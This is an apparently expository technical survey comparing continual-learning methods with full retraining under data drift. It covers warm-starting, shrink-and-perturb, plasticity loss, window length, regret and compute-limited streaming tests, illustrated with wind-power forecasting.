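Barlow Twins and I-JEPA learn features from images without labels. With I-JEPA on CIFAR-100, the full retrain beats naive fine-tuning by 10.5 points. Forgetting accounts for 5.7 of those points, measured as the difference between naive fine-tuning and the ensemble. Another 3.9 come from not training on the four parts together, and 0.9 from continuing with old weights. With Barlow Twins, forgetting accounts for only 2.0 of the 7.2-point gap.

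Hess and colleagues attribute the last part to a loss of plasticity, but they also gave every stage the same number of steps. As a result, on CIFAR-100 the continued model trained on the first quarter of the images about 208 times and the last quarter only 25 times, while the full retrain trained on every image 100 times. This uneven exposure may explain some of the difference.

The replay results show that a method can close part of the gap to a full retrain without reducing forgetting any further. On ImageNet-100 with labels, storing about 30 per cent of each earlier part gave 81.3 per cent accuracy, higher than the ensemble's, even though the ensemble forgets nothing. Replay puts old and new images in the same batch, so it also restores some of the benefit of learning them together.

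### The cost of starting from old weights

The classic evidence on starting weights comes from *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019). Ash and Adams randomly split a set of training images into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it stopped improving, and then continued training it on both. They trained a second network on both halves from random weights. The first network had access to all the data, and the data didn't drift, so neither missing data nor forgetting should have put it at a disadvantage.

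The table gives their accuracies, in per cent, on held-out images with the Adam optimizer. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Model and data | Random weights | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.7 | 69.4 |
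| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the first half of the data alone reached 70.5 per cent accuracy. Adding the second half raised accuracy by 7.5 points for a new model trained on both halves, but by only 3.9 points for the continued model. Both models fitted the training images equally well, so the continued model generalised less well to new images. Logistic regression lost almost no accuracy when continued instead of retrained. Its loss function has no separate valleys where training can get stuck, so the starting point matters little.

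Ash and Adams tried the obvious remedies. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch and ended with weights that bore little relation to their starting weights. Three kinds of regularisation improved both models, but the gap remained. Adding noise to the weights nearly closed it, but training then took 165 minutes, compared with 34 for a new model.

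### Shrink and perturb

The remedy that worked was to scale down all the weights and add a little noise before each new round of training:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Setting λ = 1 with no noise gives ordinary continued training, and λ = 0 gives a new random start. Ash and Adams tested values in between on a ResNet that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images. With λ = 0.6, it trained much faster than a network retrained from scratch each time and was just as accurate. Smaller values of λ sometimes gave higher accuracy than retraining.

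Their explanation is that a trained network is already confident about the old samples, so they produce small gradients and the new samples dominate the updates. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing its answers. In a simple network with three layers (ReLU units and no bias terms), multiplying the weights by λ = 0.6 multiplies the outputs by 0.6³, or about 0.22. If the correct class leads the only other class by 4 before the shrinking, the network gives it a probability of 98 per cent, and the loss is 0.018. Afterwards the lead is 0.86, the probability is 70 per cent and the loss is 0.35. The network still picks the same class, but the old sample now produces a larger gradient.

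This argument doesn't apply to a wind-power forecaster, because its output is a quantity rather than a choice between classes. In a network of the same simple kind, shrinking the weights would turn a forecast of 50 per cent of capacity into one of 11 per cent. The method might still be a good starting point for further training, but it would not preserve the forecasts the model had learned.

Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, confirm the penalty on a related task. They trained a ResNet-18 on 70 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on all 100, keeping all the old data. Ordinary continued training was slower and less accurate than starting afresh, and shrink-and-perturb reversed both results. Regularising the weights towards their original random values also helped. It improved the models trained from scratch too, so a learner that uses it should be compared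 with a full retrain that also uses it.

However, continued training doesn't always do worse than training a new model. Shen and colleagues also ran their ImageNet test with all the earlier images available at every stage. After the second part, continued training was behind the new model (59.96 against 61.11 per cent). The difference then shrank, and by the tenth part continued training was slightly ahead (77.61 against 77.30). Ash and Adams, by contrast, had found that the gap grew as more data arrived.

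One reason may be that the continued model trained for longer. Shen and colleagues used the same recipe at every stage, so by the end it had taken 5.5 times as many steps in total as the last new model. A lead of 0.3 points is also small enough to be chance.

### Why a trained network learns less well

There is no agreed explanation yet, partly because "loss of plasticity" covers two problems. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new training data from networks that fit it but generalise poorly, which is the problem Ash and Adams found. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) lists the main causes proposed in earlier work: units that no longer respond to any input, fewer directions in which the loss function curves, and memorisation of the early data.

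A fall in the *effective learning rate*, the size of a training step relative to the size of the weights, accounts for most of the results above. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel any change in the overall scale of the weights before them, so only the direction of those weights matters. A step of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2025) name unlimited weight growth as a main cause of plasticity loss, and found that scaling the weights down during training improved continued training.

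Shrink-and-perturb would work in the same way. In a network with normalisation, halving the weights also doubles the gradient, so a step of plain gradient descent turns the weight vector about four times as far. Raising the learning rate has a similar effect, as expected. The 2025 grokking study recovered much of the network's early ability to learn new features by raising the effective rate again. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) recreated the experiment with a small first dataset and almost removed the gap by using a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles. Ash and Adams had used a fixed rate of 0.001, while Shen and colleagues restarted their full schedule at every stage.

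This explanation is incomplete. Ash and Adams found that penalising large weights didn't close the gap, and that continued training also hurt networks without normalisation layers.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, offer a complementary account, in which training enters a region of weight space that gradient descent cannot leave. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical however long training continues. Noise would separate them, which may be why the "perturb" half of the method helps. Joudaki and colleagues also argue that the compression that helps a network generalise on fixed data drives it towards such regions. If so, a model trained well on its warm-up data could be a poor starting point for later data.

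It is unclear how much of this applies to a small forecaster that updates about ten times a year. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* finds the problem less serious when the data change gradually, as the weather does over a season. Much of the earlier evidence on language models comes from tiny networks or synthetic text, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026).

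At the wind farms, one more run per farm would show whether starting from the frozen model's weights does harm. The experimenter would load those weights and continue training on all 11,000 hours in shuffled order, with the same settings and number of steps as the full retrain. If the resulting model forecasts as well as the retrain, the old weights do no harm, and the learner's remaining gap comes from its limited access to old data, the order in which it learned, or its training settings. If it forecasts worse, even a learner that forgot nothing would probably have fallen short of the retrain.

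## When does a model that has seen less beat the full retrain?

A full retrain can lose because its settings are unsuitable, as probably happened with the autoencoder at the wind farms, but drift can make it lose even with perfect settings. Pooling gives every sample the same weight, so after the target has drifted, many of the samples reflect a relationship that no longer holds. A model trained on fewer, more recent samples may then forecast better.

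### A slowly rising target

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a quantity starts near zero, rises by 0.0001 at every step, and is measured with random noise of variance 1. Over 1,000 warm-up samples and 10,000 update samples, it rises by 1.1, roughly one standard deviation of the noise. Three models forecast its value at step 11,001 by averaging past measurements. The models differ only in which measurements they average.

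No model can forecast the noise in the next measurement, so the useful figure is the *excess error*, the expected squared error minus the noise variance. The average lags behind the target because its samples are old, which causes a bias, and some noise remains in it, which causes a variance. The midpoint of the latest k samples lies (k + 1)/2 steps before the step to be forecast, so

$$\text{excess error} = \underbrace{\left(a\,\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad a = 0.0001$$

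For the full retrain, k is 11,000, so its average lags by 5,500.5 steps. This gives a bias of 0.55 and an excess error of about 0.30, nearly all of it from bias. The frozen model averages only the first 1,000 samples, whose midpoint is 10,500.5 steps back. Its bias is 1.05 and its excess error is about 1.10.

A shorter window lags less but averages out less noise. The excess error is lowest when the window length k satisfies k³ ≈ 2/a², which gives about 585 samples. At that length, the squared bias is 0.0009 and the variance is 0.0017.

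| Model | Samples it averages | Excess error with drift | Excess error without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | First 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.001 |
| Full retrain | All 11,000 | 0.30 | 0.00009 |
| Recent window | Latest 585 | 0.003 | 0.0017 |

With drift, the model trained on a recent window of about 5 per cent of the data has less than a hundredth of the full retrain's excess error. Without drift, pooling all the data works best, and the recent-window model has a higher error than even the frozen model because it averages fewer samples.

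A small drift is enough to reverse the ranking. The 585-sample window beats the pool once the target rises by more than about 0.0000073 per step, or 0.08 over the whole record. That total rise is less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, too small to notice in a plot.

The example overstates the case for short windows, though, because its model has only one number to estimate. A few hundred samples are enough for that, and without drift the window's total error is only 0.2 per cent above the pool's. A network with thousands of weights needs far more data, so discarding most of the record would increase its error much more.

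Old samples are useful here too. A model that fits a straight line to all 11,000 samples and extends it by one step has an excess error of about 0.0004, a seventh of the recent window's. The pooled average does badly because it can't represent the change. In general, a full retrain can make good use of outdated samples only if its inputs show which samples are outdated. Fitting a line is also risky, because its forecasts will drift away from the target if the trend stops.

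### Retraining on a recent window

In practice, using the recent window means training a new model on only the latest data, and it is hard to choose how far back to go. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, consider a mean that moves by at most Δ per period. The best window length is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3), which gives 464 for the example above, and the steady upward trend multiplies this by 1.26. If the drift is eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long. Operators seldom know how fast their data drift, which limits the formula's practical use.

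Electricity prices show how much the answer can vary. Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022), in *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*, forecast hourly prices a day ahead in four markets. Their model is a linear regression on recent prices, the day of the week and official forecasts of demand and, where available, wind and solar output. They re-estimated it every day on the latest 56 to 728 days and scored it on 916 days, from June 2017 to the end of 2019. The table shows mean absolute errors, which are comparable only within a column because price levels differ.

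| Training window | Germany | Scandinavia | Spain | United States (PJM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 5.339 | 2.210 | 3.181 | 3.674 |
| 364 days | 5.599 | 2.163 | 3.141 | 3.352 |
| 728 days | 5.875 | 2.241 | 3.264 | 3.308 |
| Best window in hindsight | 5.139 | 2.159 | 3.100 | 3.299 |

In Germany, the model that used eight weeks of data had an error 9 per cent lower than the one that used two years. In the American market, its error was 11 per cent higher. In Scandinavia and Spain, one year of data gave a lower error than either. The same model forecast the same commodity over the same dates in each market, so two experimenters who each tested only one market could have reached opposite conclusions.

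Uniejewski and Maciejowska conclude that nobody can choose the best window length in advance, so they averaged six forecasts, three from windows of 56 to 112 days and three from windows of about two years. In every market, the average had an error 2 to 9 per cent lower than that of the best single window chosen in hindsight. Forecasts from short windows follow recent changes and those from long windows are more stable, so some of their errors cancel. They took the six lengths from earlier studies and warn that a set that suits one market may not suit another.

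Han and colleagues' method uses the data to choose the window. It computes the average over every possible window. If a long window's average differs from a shorter one's by more than noise could explain, the long window probably contains outdated data. The method picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and estimated noise. They prove that its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best window's, even though the method doesn't take the drift as an input.

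The method estimates how good a model is now. It compares two models using the difference between their losses on the same samples. An operator could use it to choose between a full retrain and a recent-window model if both had been making forecasts for some time. The guarantee assumes independent samples, so it would be too optimistic for hourly weather data.

Old data also loses value in language. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate language model on each year of three collections of web text, using the same amount of text each time, and tested every model on every year. Loss relative to a model trained on the test year rose smoothly with the gap between the training and test years, and rose faster when the training year came first. A year of old text is therefore a poor substitute for a year of new text, but the experiment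 didn't test whether adding old text to new does harm, because each model trained on only one year.

### Ninety-five power series

The study by He and colleagues is the closest test of this question on a real stream with the three-phase design. Its data cover about 23 months at 15-minute intervals, for 7 generators, 59 consumers and 29 residual loads (consumption without its own meter, estimated from substation totals). The warm-up phase has 10,000 samples (104 days), the update phase 54,764 (about 570 days) and the evaluation phase 3,000 (31 days).

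The design follows the 2021 experiment. The 23 inputs are 13 weather variables and 10 numbers that encode the time of day, the weekday and the time of year. He and colleagues compared six ways of updating the model:

- **Online EWC**, as in 2021.
- **Online EWC with familiar samples**, which adds to each update some samples that the model already forecast well.
- **Random replay**, which draws old samples evenly from the whole past.
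- **Recent replay**, which draws them only from the last three, five or seven updates.
- **Recent replay with decay**, which does the same but takes more from the latest updates.
- **Generated replay**, which produces imitation samples from a saved copy of the model.

The table gives root mean squared errors, averaged over the 95 series.

| Model | Power, update phase | Power, final month | Weather reconstruction, final month |
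|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.157 | 0.165 | 0.203 |
| Online EWC | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Online EWC with familiar samples | 0.112 | 0.135 | 0.208 |
| Random replay | 0.086 | 0.159 | 0.053 |
| Recent replay | 0.080 | 0.161 | 0.057 |
| Recent replay with decay | 0.083 | 0.158 | 0.058 |
| Generated replay | 0.046 | 0.152 | 0.045 |
| Full retrain | 0.037 | 0.142 | 0.021 |

On the power task in the final month, the two weight-penalty methods had errors about 1 and 5 per cent lower than the full retrain. Neither keeps an archive of old data, and they fitted the update phase worst of all the updated models. The four replay methods kept more of the past and did worse than the retrain. On weather reconstruction, the retrain had less than half the error of the best continual learner.

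He and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of drift. They consider the weather fairly stable, with short fluctuations and a yearly pattern, so a model benefits from remembering all of it. They think the relation between weather and power changes gradually, citing as evidence the rise in the retrain's power error from 0.041 on held-out data to 0.142 in the final month. Online EWC slowly relaxes its protection of old knowledge, so it could have adapted to the new relation more easily.

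This is plausible and agrees with the calculation for the rising target. None of the time inputs identifies the year, so the retrain can't distinguish a June sample in the first year from one in the second. If the relation had changed in between, the retrain would learn a compromise between the old and new relations.

But the evidence for a changed relation is weak. The retrain's error in reconstructing the weather rose sevenfold over the same interval, from 0.003 to 0.021, and He and colleagues treat that error as stable. A rise in error may also come from an unusual final month or from the retrain overfitting its training data.

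The replay results don't give much support either to the explanation that old samples were misleading the model. If they were, replaying samples from recent updates should have helped, but recent replay was no better than random replay (0.161 against 0.159). This is a weak test because the predictors made only about seven updates on average. A replay window of seven updates covers nearly all of them, so the two methods may have been almost the same for many series.

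The small lead of the two weight-penalty methods can't come from fresher data. They updated their predictors about six times in 570 days, or once every three months, so on average their last update would have come several weeks before the final month. The retrain had trained on data right up to that month. The lead could come from giving recent data more weight, or from a difference in training that has nothing to do with drift.

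Choosing the update settings by the final model's error on the update data may also have affected the ranking. This rule favours settings that fit the past year and a half well. For a replay method, those may be the settings that retain old data most strongly, which would be a disadvantage if the relation has changed. Choosing settings by the error of forecasts made before each update would have been closer to the real task.

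Finally, the differences are small compared with the spread across the 95 series. If the series were independent, each average would have a standard error of about 0.008, slightly more than the larger of the two leads (0.007). The safest conclusion is that the weight-penalty methods matched the full retrain on power, which is still notable for methods that keep no archive.

Training a new model on only the last six or twelve months of data would test the drift explanation directly. If this model also beat the full retrain, the older data would probably be hurting the full retrain's performance. If it did worse, the advantage of the weight-penalty methods would need another explanation.

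### Joint against independent learning

In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of when keeping old data helps. They divide the stream into tasks, periods in which the data distribution stays the same, and compare two learners. The *independent learner* starts each task from random weights and trains only on that task's data. The *joint learner* keeps its weights from task to task and trains on samples from the current task and all earlier ones.

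Both take the same number of training steps with the same batch size. The score is the error on the current task, averaged over the time the learner spends on it, so slow learning counts against a model even if it ends up accurate. Unlike a full retrain, the joint learner never starts afresh. In the terms used so far, it is continued training on all the data.

The joint learner's advantage splits into two parts:

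$$\underbrace{E_{\text{ind}} - E_{\text{joint}}}_{\text{joint advantage}} = -\,I + \left(\delta_{\text{ind}} - \delta_{\text{joint}}\right)$$

Here E is a learner's average error during the task. The *instability* I is how much worse the joint learner is than the independent one once both have finished learning. It is positive when old tasks pull the joint learner towards a compromise. The *transient error* δ is the average extra error a learner makes before reaching its final error. It is usually larger for the independent learner, which has to learn everything again.

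The instability stays the same however long a task lasts, while the transient errors shrink because the learner spreads them over more steps. If the instability is positive, there is therefore a *critical task duration* beyond which the joint learner is worse:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{N\delta_{\text{ind}} - N\delta_{\text{joint}}}{I}$$

N is the number of steps in a task, so Nδ is the total loss from catching up. Suppose this loss is 240 for the independent learner and 60 for the joint learner, and the instability is 0.02. Joint learning then does better on tasks shorter than 9,000 steps. If the instability is zero or negative, the theory gives no task length beyond which keeping old data does harm.

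Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks. CLEAR is Lin and colleagues' collection of dated photographs, with one task per year. MD5 combines five unrelated image collections (cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets). MT10 has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer. The scores are average accuracies for CLEAR and MD5 and success rates for MT10.

| Benchmark | Independent learner | Joint learner | Joint advantage |
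|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 |
| MD5 | 0.470 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| MT10 | 0.514 | 0.274 | −0.240 |

The photographs in CLEAR change slowly, and old ones remain useful. The measured instability was close to zero, so the whole advantage came from faster learning. When the tasks were four times as long, the advantage fell from 0.216 to 0.10 but stayed positive, as the theory predicts.

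The other two results are harder to attribute to drift. In MD5, all five collections share one set of 30 outputs, so the same output stands for a car model in one task and a dish in another. This conflict is much more severe than in most data streams. On MT10, the joint learner collected more experience than the independent learner but made the same number of updates, spread over as many as ten tasks. Some of its deficit may therefore come from too little training on the current task, and more computation might have reduced it.

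A more controlled experiment used CIFAR-10 and changed either the images or the labels from task to task. Scrambling the pixels in the central part of each image gave an instability of −0.02, and scrambling the whole image gave about 0.001. Assigning wrong labels to 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the training images gave 0.014, 0.047 and 0.137. In line with the distinction between the two kinds of drift, old data did little harm when only the inputs had changed, and more harm the more their labels contradicted the new ones. But the test images kept their correct labels, so the experiment measures the harm from contradictory training data, not how well a learner follows a real change.

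Instability also depends on the training method. In simulations with deep linear networks, two ways of scaling the weights and learning rates produced instabilities several orders of magnitude apart on the same kind of drifting data. Ash and Adams' results fit this too, since continued training did worse than a fresh start in their experiments even though the data never changed.

How much to remember depends on the form of the drift. For a simplified case with quadratic losses, Lanzillotta and colleagues study a learner that trains on the latest W tasks:

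- If the best solution moves around within a limited region, the learner should keep everything.
- If it moves steadily in one direction, the learner should keep only the current task.
- If it wanders at random, the best window is somewhere in between.

In simulations of random wandering, the best window shrank from 173 tasks when each task lasted one step to 17 at ten steps, 2 at a hundred and 1 at a thousand. The rule for steady movement is consistent with the 585-sample window because W counts whole tasks, and new samples keep arriving within each task.

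At a wind farm, seasonal weather recurs every year, while wear on the turbines is closer to a permanent change. A real stream contains both kinds of change, so any single window length is a compromise. Discarding everything older than six months would remove outdated data about the turbines, but also winter data that would help the model predict the next winter.

The three-phase test scores only the finished models, so errors made while catching up hardly affect its result, which is close to a measure of the instability alone. A joint learner could have a slightly higher error in the evaluation phase even after giving much better forecasts throughout the update phase.

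Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that full retention isn't always optimal, which is weaker than proving it harmful. Their score counts only performance on the current task, and they say that joint training rightly remains the standard where memory matters for its own sake. A forecaster that must still handle a rare storm type from three years ago is such a case. Their proofs cover quadratic losses, and for deep networks they have only experiments. They also leave one control to future work, an independent learner that keeps its weights between tasks. Without it, their benchmarks can't separate the benefit of old data from that of old weights.

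More data can also fail to help for reasons other than conflict between old and new data. In the driving experiment by Li and colleagues, joint training brought one planner's predicted paths closer to the recorded ones without improving its simulated driving score. So whether the model that has seen less is better can depend on which score is used.

### The best fixed model in hindsight

Online learning, the branch of theory that studies learners who receive data one step at a time, has a reference that is easy to confuse with the full retrain. The standard measure there is *static regret*, which *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) defines as

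$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u)$$

Here fₜ is the loss at step t, xₜ is the learner's choice at that step, and u is a fixed choice, usually the one with the lowest total loss over all T steps. *Dynamical Models and Tracking Regret in Online Convex Programming* (2013) describes static regret as a comparison with a batch algorithm that has all the data at once, which sounds just like a full retrain.

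The best fixed model in hindsight is the one that does best on the samples that count towards the score, whereas a full retrain learns only from the samples that came before them. Without drift, the two are nearly the same, but with drift they can differ a lot.

The table gives the models' average excess error on the rising target when they forecast every step of an evaluation phase of 1,000 or 10,000 steps. The error is measured against the underlying target to leave out the noise in individual measurements.

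| Model | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value in hindsight | 0.0008 | 0.083 |
| Recent window, updated at every step | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| Recent window, not updated during evaluation | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| Full retrain | 0.36 | 1.19 |

No model that stays fixed during the evaluation phase can beat the best fixed value in hindsight, and all the models in the three-phase test stay fixed. But finding that value requires the answers, so nobody could forecast with it. The full retrain can be built in practice, but other models can beat it. Here a model trained on the latest 585 samples does so easily.

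A learner that keeps updating can beat even the best fixed value. Over 1,000 steps the target hardly moves, and the fixed value has the lower error. Over 10,000 steps the target moves by one unit, and the updated window's error is about 30 times lower. A continual learner can therefore have negative regret without any leak or mistake in the experiment.

For this reason, *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) says the best fixed decision may be an over-optimistic reference when the optimum drifts. The usual alternative is *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may change over time. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that this test is stricter, because a changing sequence can have a lower total loss than any fixed choice.

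The stricter test is too strict if the reference may pick the best choice at every step, because it will then also fit the random noise. In the rising-target example, it would equal each measurement and have zero error, while no real forecaster can get its error below the noise variance of 1. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* therefore recommends comparing the learner with sequences of choices that range from never changing to changing at every step.

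A version of the hindsight reference could serve as a diagnostic in the three-phase test. On the regional grid, the full retrain's error of 0.142 in the final month could mean that the relation between weather and power had changed or that the month was hard to forecast. An experimenter could train a model on all the earlier data plus some days of that month, and score it on the remaining days. If the error stayed near 0.14, the month was probably just hard to forecast. If it fell sharply, the earlier data lacked information about that month that a learner with faster updates might have picked up.

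## What has to be held equal besides the data?

The three-phase test runs the full retrain only once, at the end of the update phase. An operator who relied on retraining would need an up-to-date model throughout that phase, and so would have to retrain many times. The test leaves out most of that computation. Differences in memory and in which layers may change can also favour one method over another, even when all the methods receive the same data.

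### What repeated retraining costs

Suppose the operator of a wind farm has 1,000 warm-up hours and trains a new model after every 1,000 of the next 10,000. The first retrain uses 2,000 hours, the next uses 3,000, and the tenth uses 11,000. For each pass through the data, the ten retrains together process 65,000 samples. With W warm-up samples and n blocks of B new samples, the total per pass is

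$$nW + B\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

| Way of training | Samples per pass, over the whole update phase |
|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning after every 1,000 hours | 10,000 |
| One full retrain at the end | 11,000 |
| Replay with one old sample for each new one | 20,000 |
| A full retrain after every 1,000 hours | 65,000 |

The total for repeated retraining grows with the square of n, so its gap with naive fine-tuning widens. After 50,000 new hours, or nearly six years, retraining would have processed 1.3 million samples per pass and fine-tuning 50,000. But an operator who needs a new model only once a year is closer to the second row, where retraining processes hardly more samples than fine-tuning.

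Sample counts are a rough measure because some methods do more work per sample. Online EWC, for example, also has to estimate how much each weight matters. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (2024) sets a compute budget that covers every operation training requires, including such estimates, and converts the total into a number of ordinary training steps. *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) instead compares the total run times of replay, EWC and a third method with that of joint retraining. Run time is closer to what an operator pays for, but it is harder to compare between studies because it depends on the hardware and the code.

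Reporting each method's compute doesn't make the comparison equal, however, because a method can use ten times as much as the others and still rank first on accuracy.

### A stream that doesn't wait

Most tests let a method finish its update before the next data arrive. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), a model can usually train on each new portion of data until it converges. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) removes this allowance. Its example is a system that checks 350,000 tweets a minute for misinformation. If the model needs ten minutes to train on one minute of tweets, about 3.1 million more will arrive before it finishes. The platform can't delay them, so an older version of the model has to check them.

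Their test imitates this situation as follows:

1. The stream delivers a batch, and the newest finished model predicts the labels.
2. The true labels arrive, and the software scores the predictions.
3. If the method isn't already busy training, it starts training on this batch.
4. If the method costs k times as much as the stream allows, the update takes k steps. Meanwhile the old model goes on predicting, and the method skips the k − 1 batches that arrive.

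A method that is twice as costly therefore updates half as often. Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, write the number of batches skipped per update as

$$S = \max(0,\ \rho - 1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{compute needed to train on one batch}}{\text{compute available between batches}}$$

The available compute depends on both the hardware and the stream. Doubling the computer's speed has the same effect on ρ as halving the rate at which data arrive.

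Ghunaim and colleagues used CLOC, a stream of 39 million dated photographs, where the task is to decide which of 712 places a photograph comes from. Every method started from the same pretrained network and could store 40,000 images. Simple replay, which at each step trains on 128 new images and 128 stored ones drawn at random, needed the least computation. The researchers assumed that it was only just fast enough to keep up with the stream, and compared the number of arithmetic operations each other method needed with the number replay needed.

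| Method | How it differs from simple replay | Relative cost | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | – | 1 | 20.27 |
| ACE | Treats new and stored images differently in the loss | 1 | 19.42 |
| LwF | Keeps outputs close to those of an earlier model | 4/3 | 18.69 |
| RWalk | Penalises changes to important weights | 2 | 16.07 |
| MIR | Chooses which stored images to replay | 5/2 | 11.89 |
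| PoLRS | Trains three copies to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.59 |
| GSS | Chooses a diverse set of images to store | 6 | 9.10 |

Simple replay beat them all, and apart from MIR and PoLRS, the methods that needed more computation were less accurate. But the slower methods also trained on fewer images and made their predictions with older models. Ghunaim and colleagues therefore gave simple replay extra training steps on each batch, so that it was as slow as each rival in turn and skipped as many batches. Simple replay was still more accurate, by up to 3.5 points.

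The assumed speed of the stream also favours simple replay, which by definition never skips a batch, so they ran a slower stream as well, on which all methods had time to train on every batch. Simple replay used the spare time for extra training steps and beat GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5. RWalk beat simple replay when replay took no extra steps but lost to it when replay did, so RWalk would have looked like an improvement in a test that ignored compute.

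Later work has largely confirmed the result for methods that update the whole network. Arockiaraj and colleagues cite several studies in which simple replay often beats more elaborate methods under limited compute. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) fixed the compute for updating image-text models on a benchmark built from 63 datasets. They found that continual-learning methods kept old knowledge well, while plain fine-tuning learned new material better. Fine-tuning and then merging the weights of different versions of a model did well at both.

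DuoCL shows that a more elaborate method can win if most of its learning takes almost no extra compute. The network already computes features for every image to predict its label, and DuoCL adds these features to running totals from which it can calculate a new output layer directly, without gradient descent. A slower process, sized to fit the remaining compute, updates the rest of the network. Across four datasets and three compute budgets, DuoCL's accuracy was on average 9.67 points higher than the best gradient-descent method's. Its lead over methods that only recalculate the output layer was smaller, at most 4.00 points on a set of deliberately corrupted images. Much of the larger lead may therefore come from recalculating the output layer.

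A wind farm produces one sample an hour, so even a full retrain would finish long before enough new data had arrived for the next one. None of the four models would skip any data, and the real-time test would rank them as an ordinary test does. The real-time test could change the ranking for a company with one computer and thousands of sites, or for a system that processes tweets.

The timing of a method's computation matters as well as the amount. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) compares a learner that replays old samples during the stream with one that saves all its replay for an offline phase. The second learner doesn't repair what it has forgotten until the offline phase, and it was right on 87.6 per cent of incoming data, against 97.7 per cent for the first. Testing only the final model would miss those errors. A scheduled full retrain has the same weakness, so in a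 streaming test the new model should start forecasting only once its training would have finished.

### Reaching the retrain's accuracy sooner

Instead of fixing the compute and measuring accuracy, an experimenter can fix the accuracy and measure the compute. Verwimp and colleagues did this in their work on continued training, *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*. All the old data stay available, and the target is the final accuracy of a model trained from scratch on old and new data together. Let s(f, a) be the first training step at which model f reaches accuracy a. The speed-up is then

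$$L_r = \frac{s(f_{\text{scratch}},\ a_{\text{scratch}})}{s\!\left(f,\ \tfrac{r}{100}\,a_{\text{scratch}}\right)}$$

L₁₀₀ = 2 means that the continued model matched the full retrain's final accuracy in half as many steps. L₉₉ sets the target at 99 per cent of that accuracy. Step counts are comparable only if every step takes the same amount of computation, so both models have the same architecture and batch size.

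They combined shrink-and-perturb and the penalty towards the original random weights with two other changes. They replayed the easiest and hardest tenths of the old samples much less often, because a model has little left to learn from the easiest and never learns the hardest. They also lowered the learning rate over fewer steps. The table shows results for a network that had already learned 70 classes of CIFAR-100 and then trained on all 100, and for new models trained with the same changes.

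| Changes | Continued training: accuracy (%) | L₁₀₀ | New model: accuracy (%) | L₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.26 | Not reached | 65.92 | 1.00 |
| All except the shorter schedule | 69.47 | 1.84 | 68.31 | 1.52 |
| All, with a schedule a quarter as long | 68.26 | 5.32 | 63.74 | Not reached |

Most of the speed-up in the middle row doesn't depend on the old weights, because a new model with the same changes is also 1.52 times as fast as the original retrain. The old weights make a large difference only in the last row, where the schedule is too short for a new model.

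Verwimp and colleagues report up to 2.7 times less computation, but the factor depends on which retrain is the reference. The 5.32 in the table becomes 4.34 when the reference is a retrain with the same weight penalty, which is the fairer comparison. The unmodified retrain has an L₉₉ of 1.33, because it came within 1 per cent of its final accuracy after three quarters of its steps. A method with an L₉₉ of 2 is therefore only 1.5 times as fast as the retrain at reaching that accuracy.

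At the wind farm, a speed-up of 2.7 would reduce the compute for the ten retrains from 65,000 samples per pass to the equivalent of about 24,000. That is still more than twice the compute for naive fine-tuning, but the model would have trained on all the data.

The measure has two drawbacks for a drifting stream. Nobody knows the target accuracy without running the retrain, so researchers can use the measure to compare how fast methods are, but an operator can't use it to decide when to stop training. The retrain may also be poor when old data are misleading, and a method could then show a large speed-up because the target is easy to reach. Researchers should therefore report the final errors of both models beside the speed-up.

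### Memory in one unit

Verwimp and colleagues leave storage unlimited because disks cost little compared with training. Roth and colleagues also allow unlimited storage, but their measure of compute accounts for the peak memory training needs on the processor, which is far more expensive than disk space.

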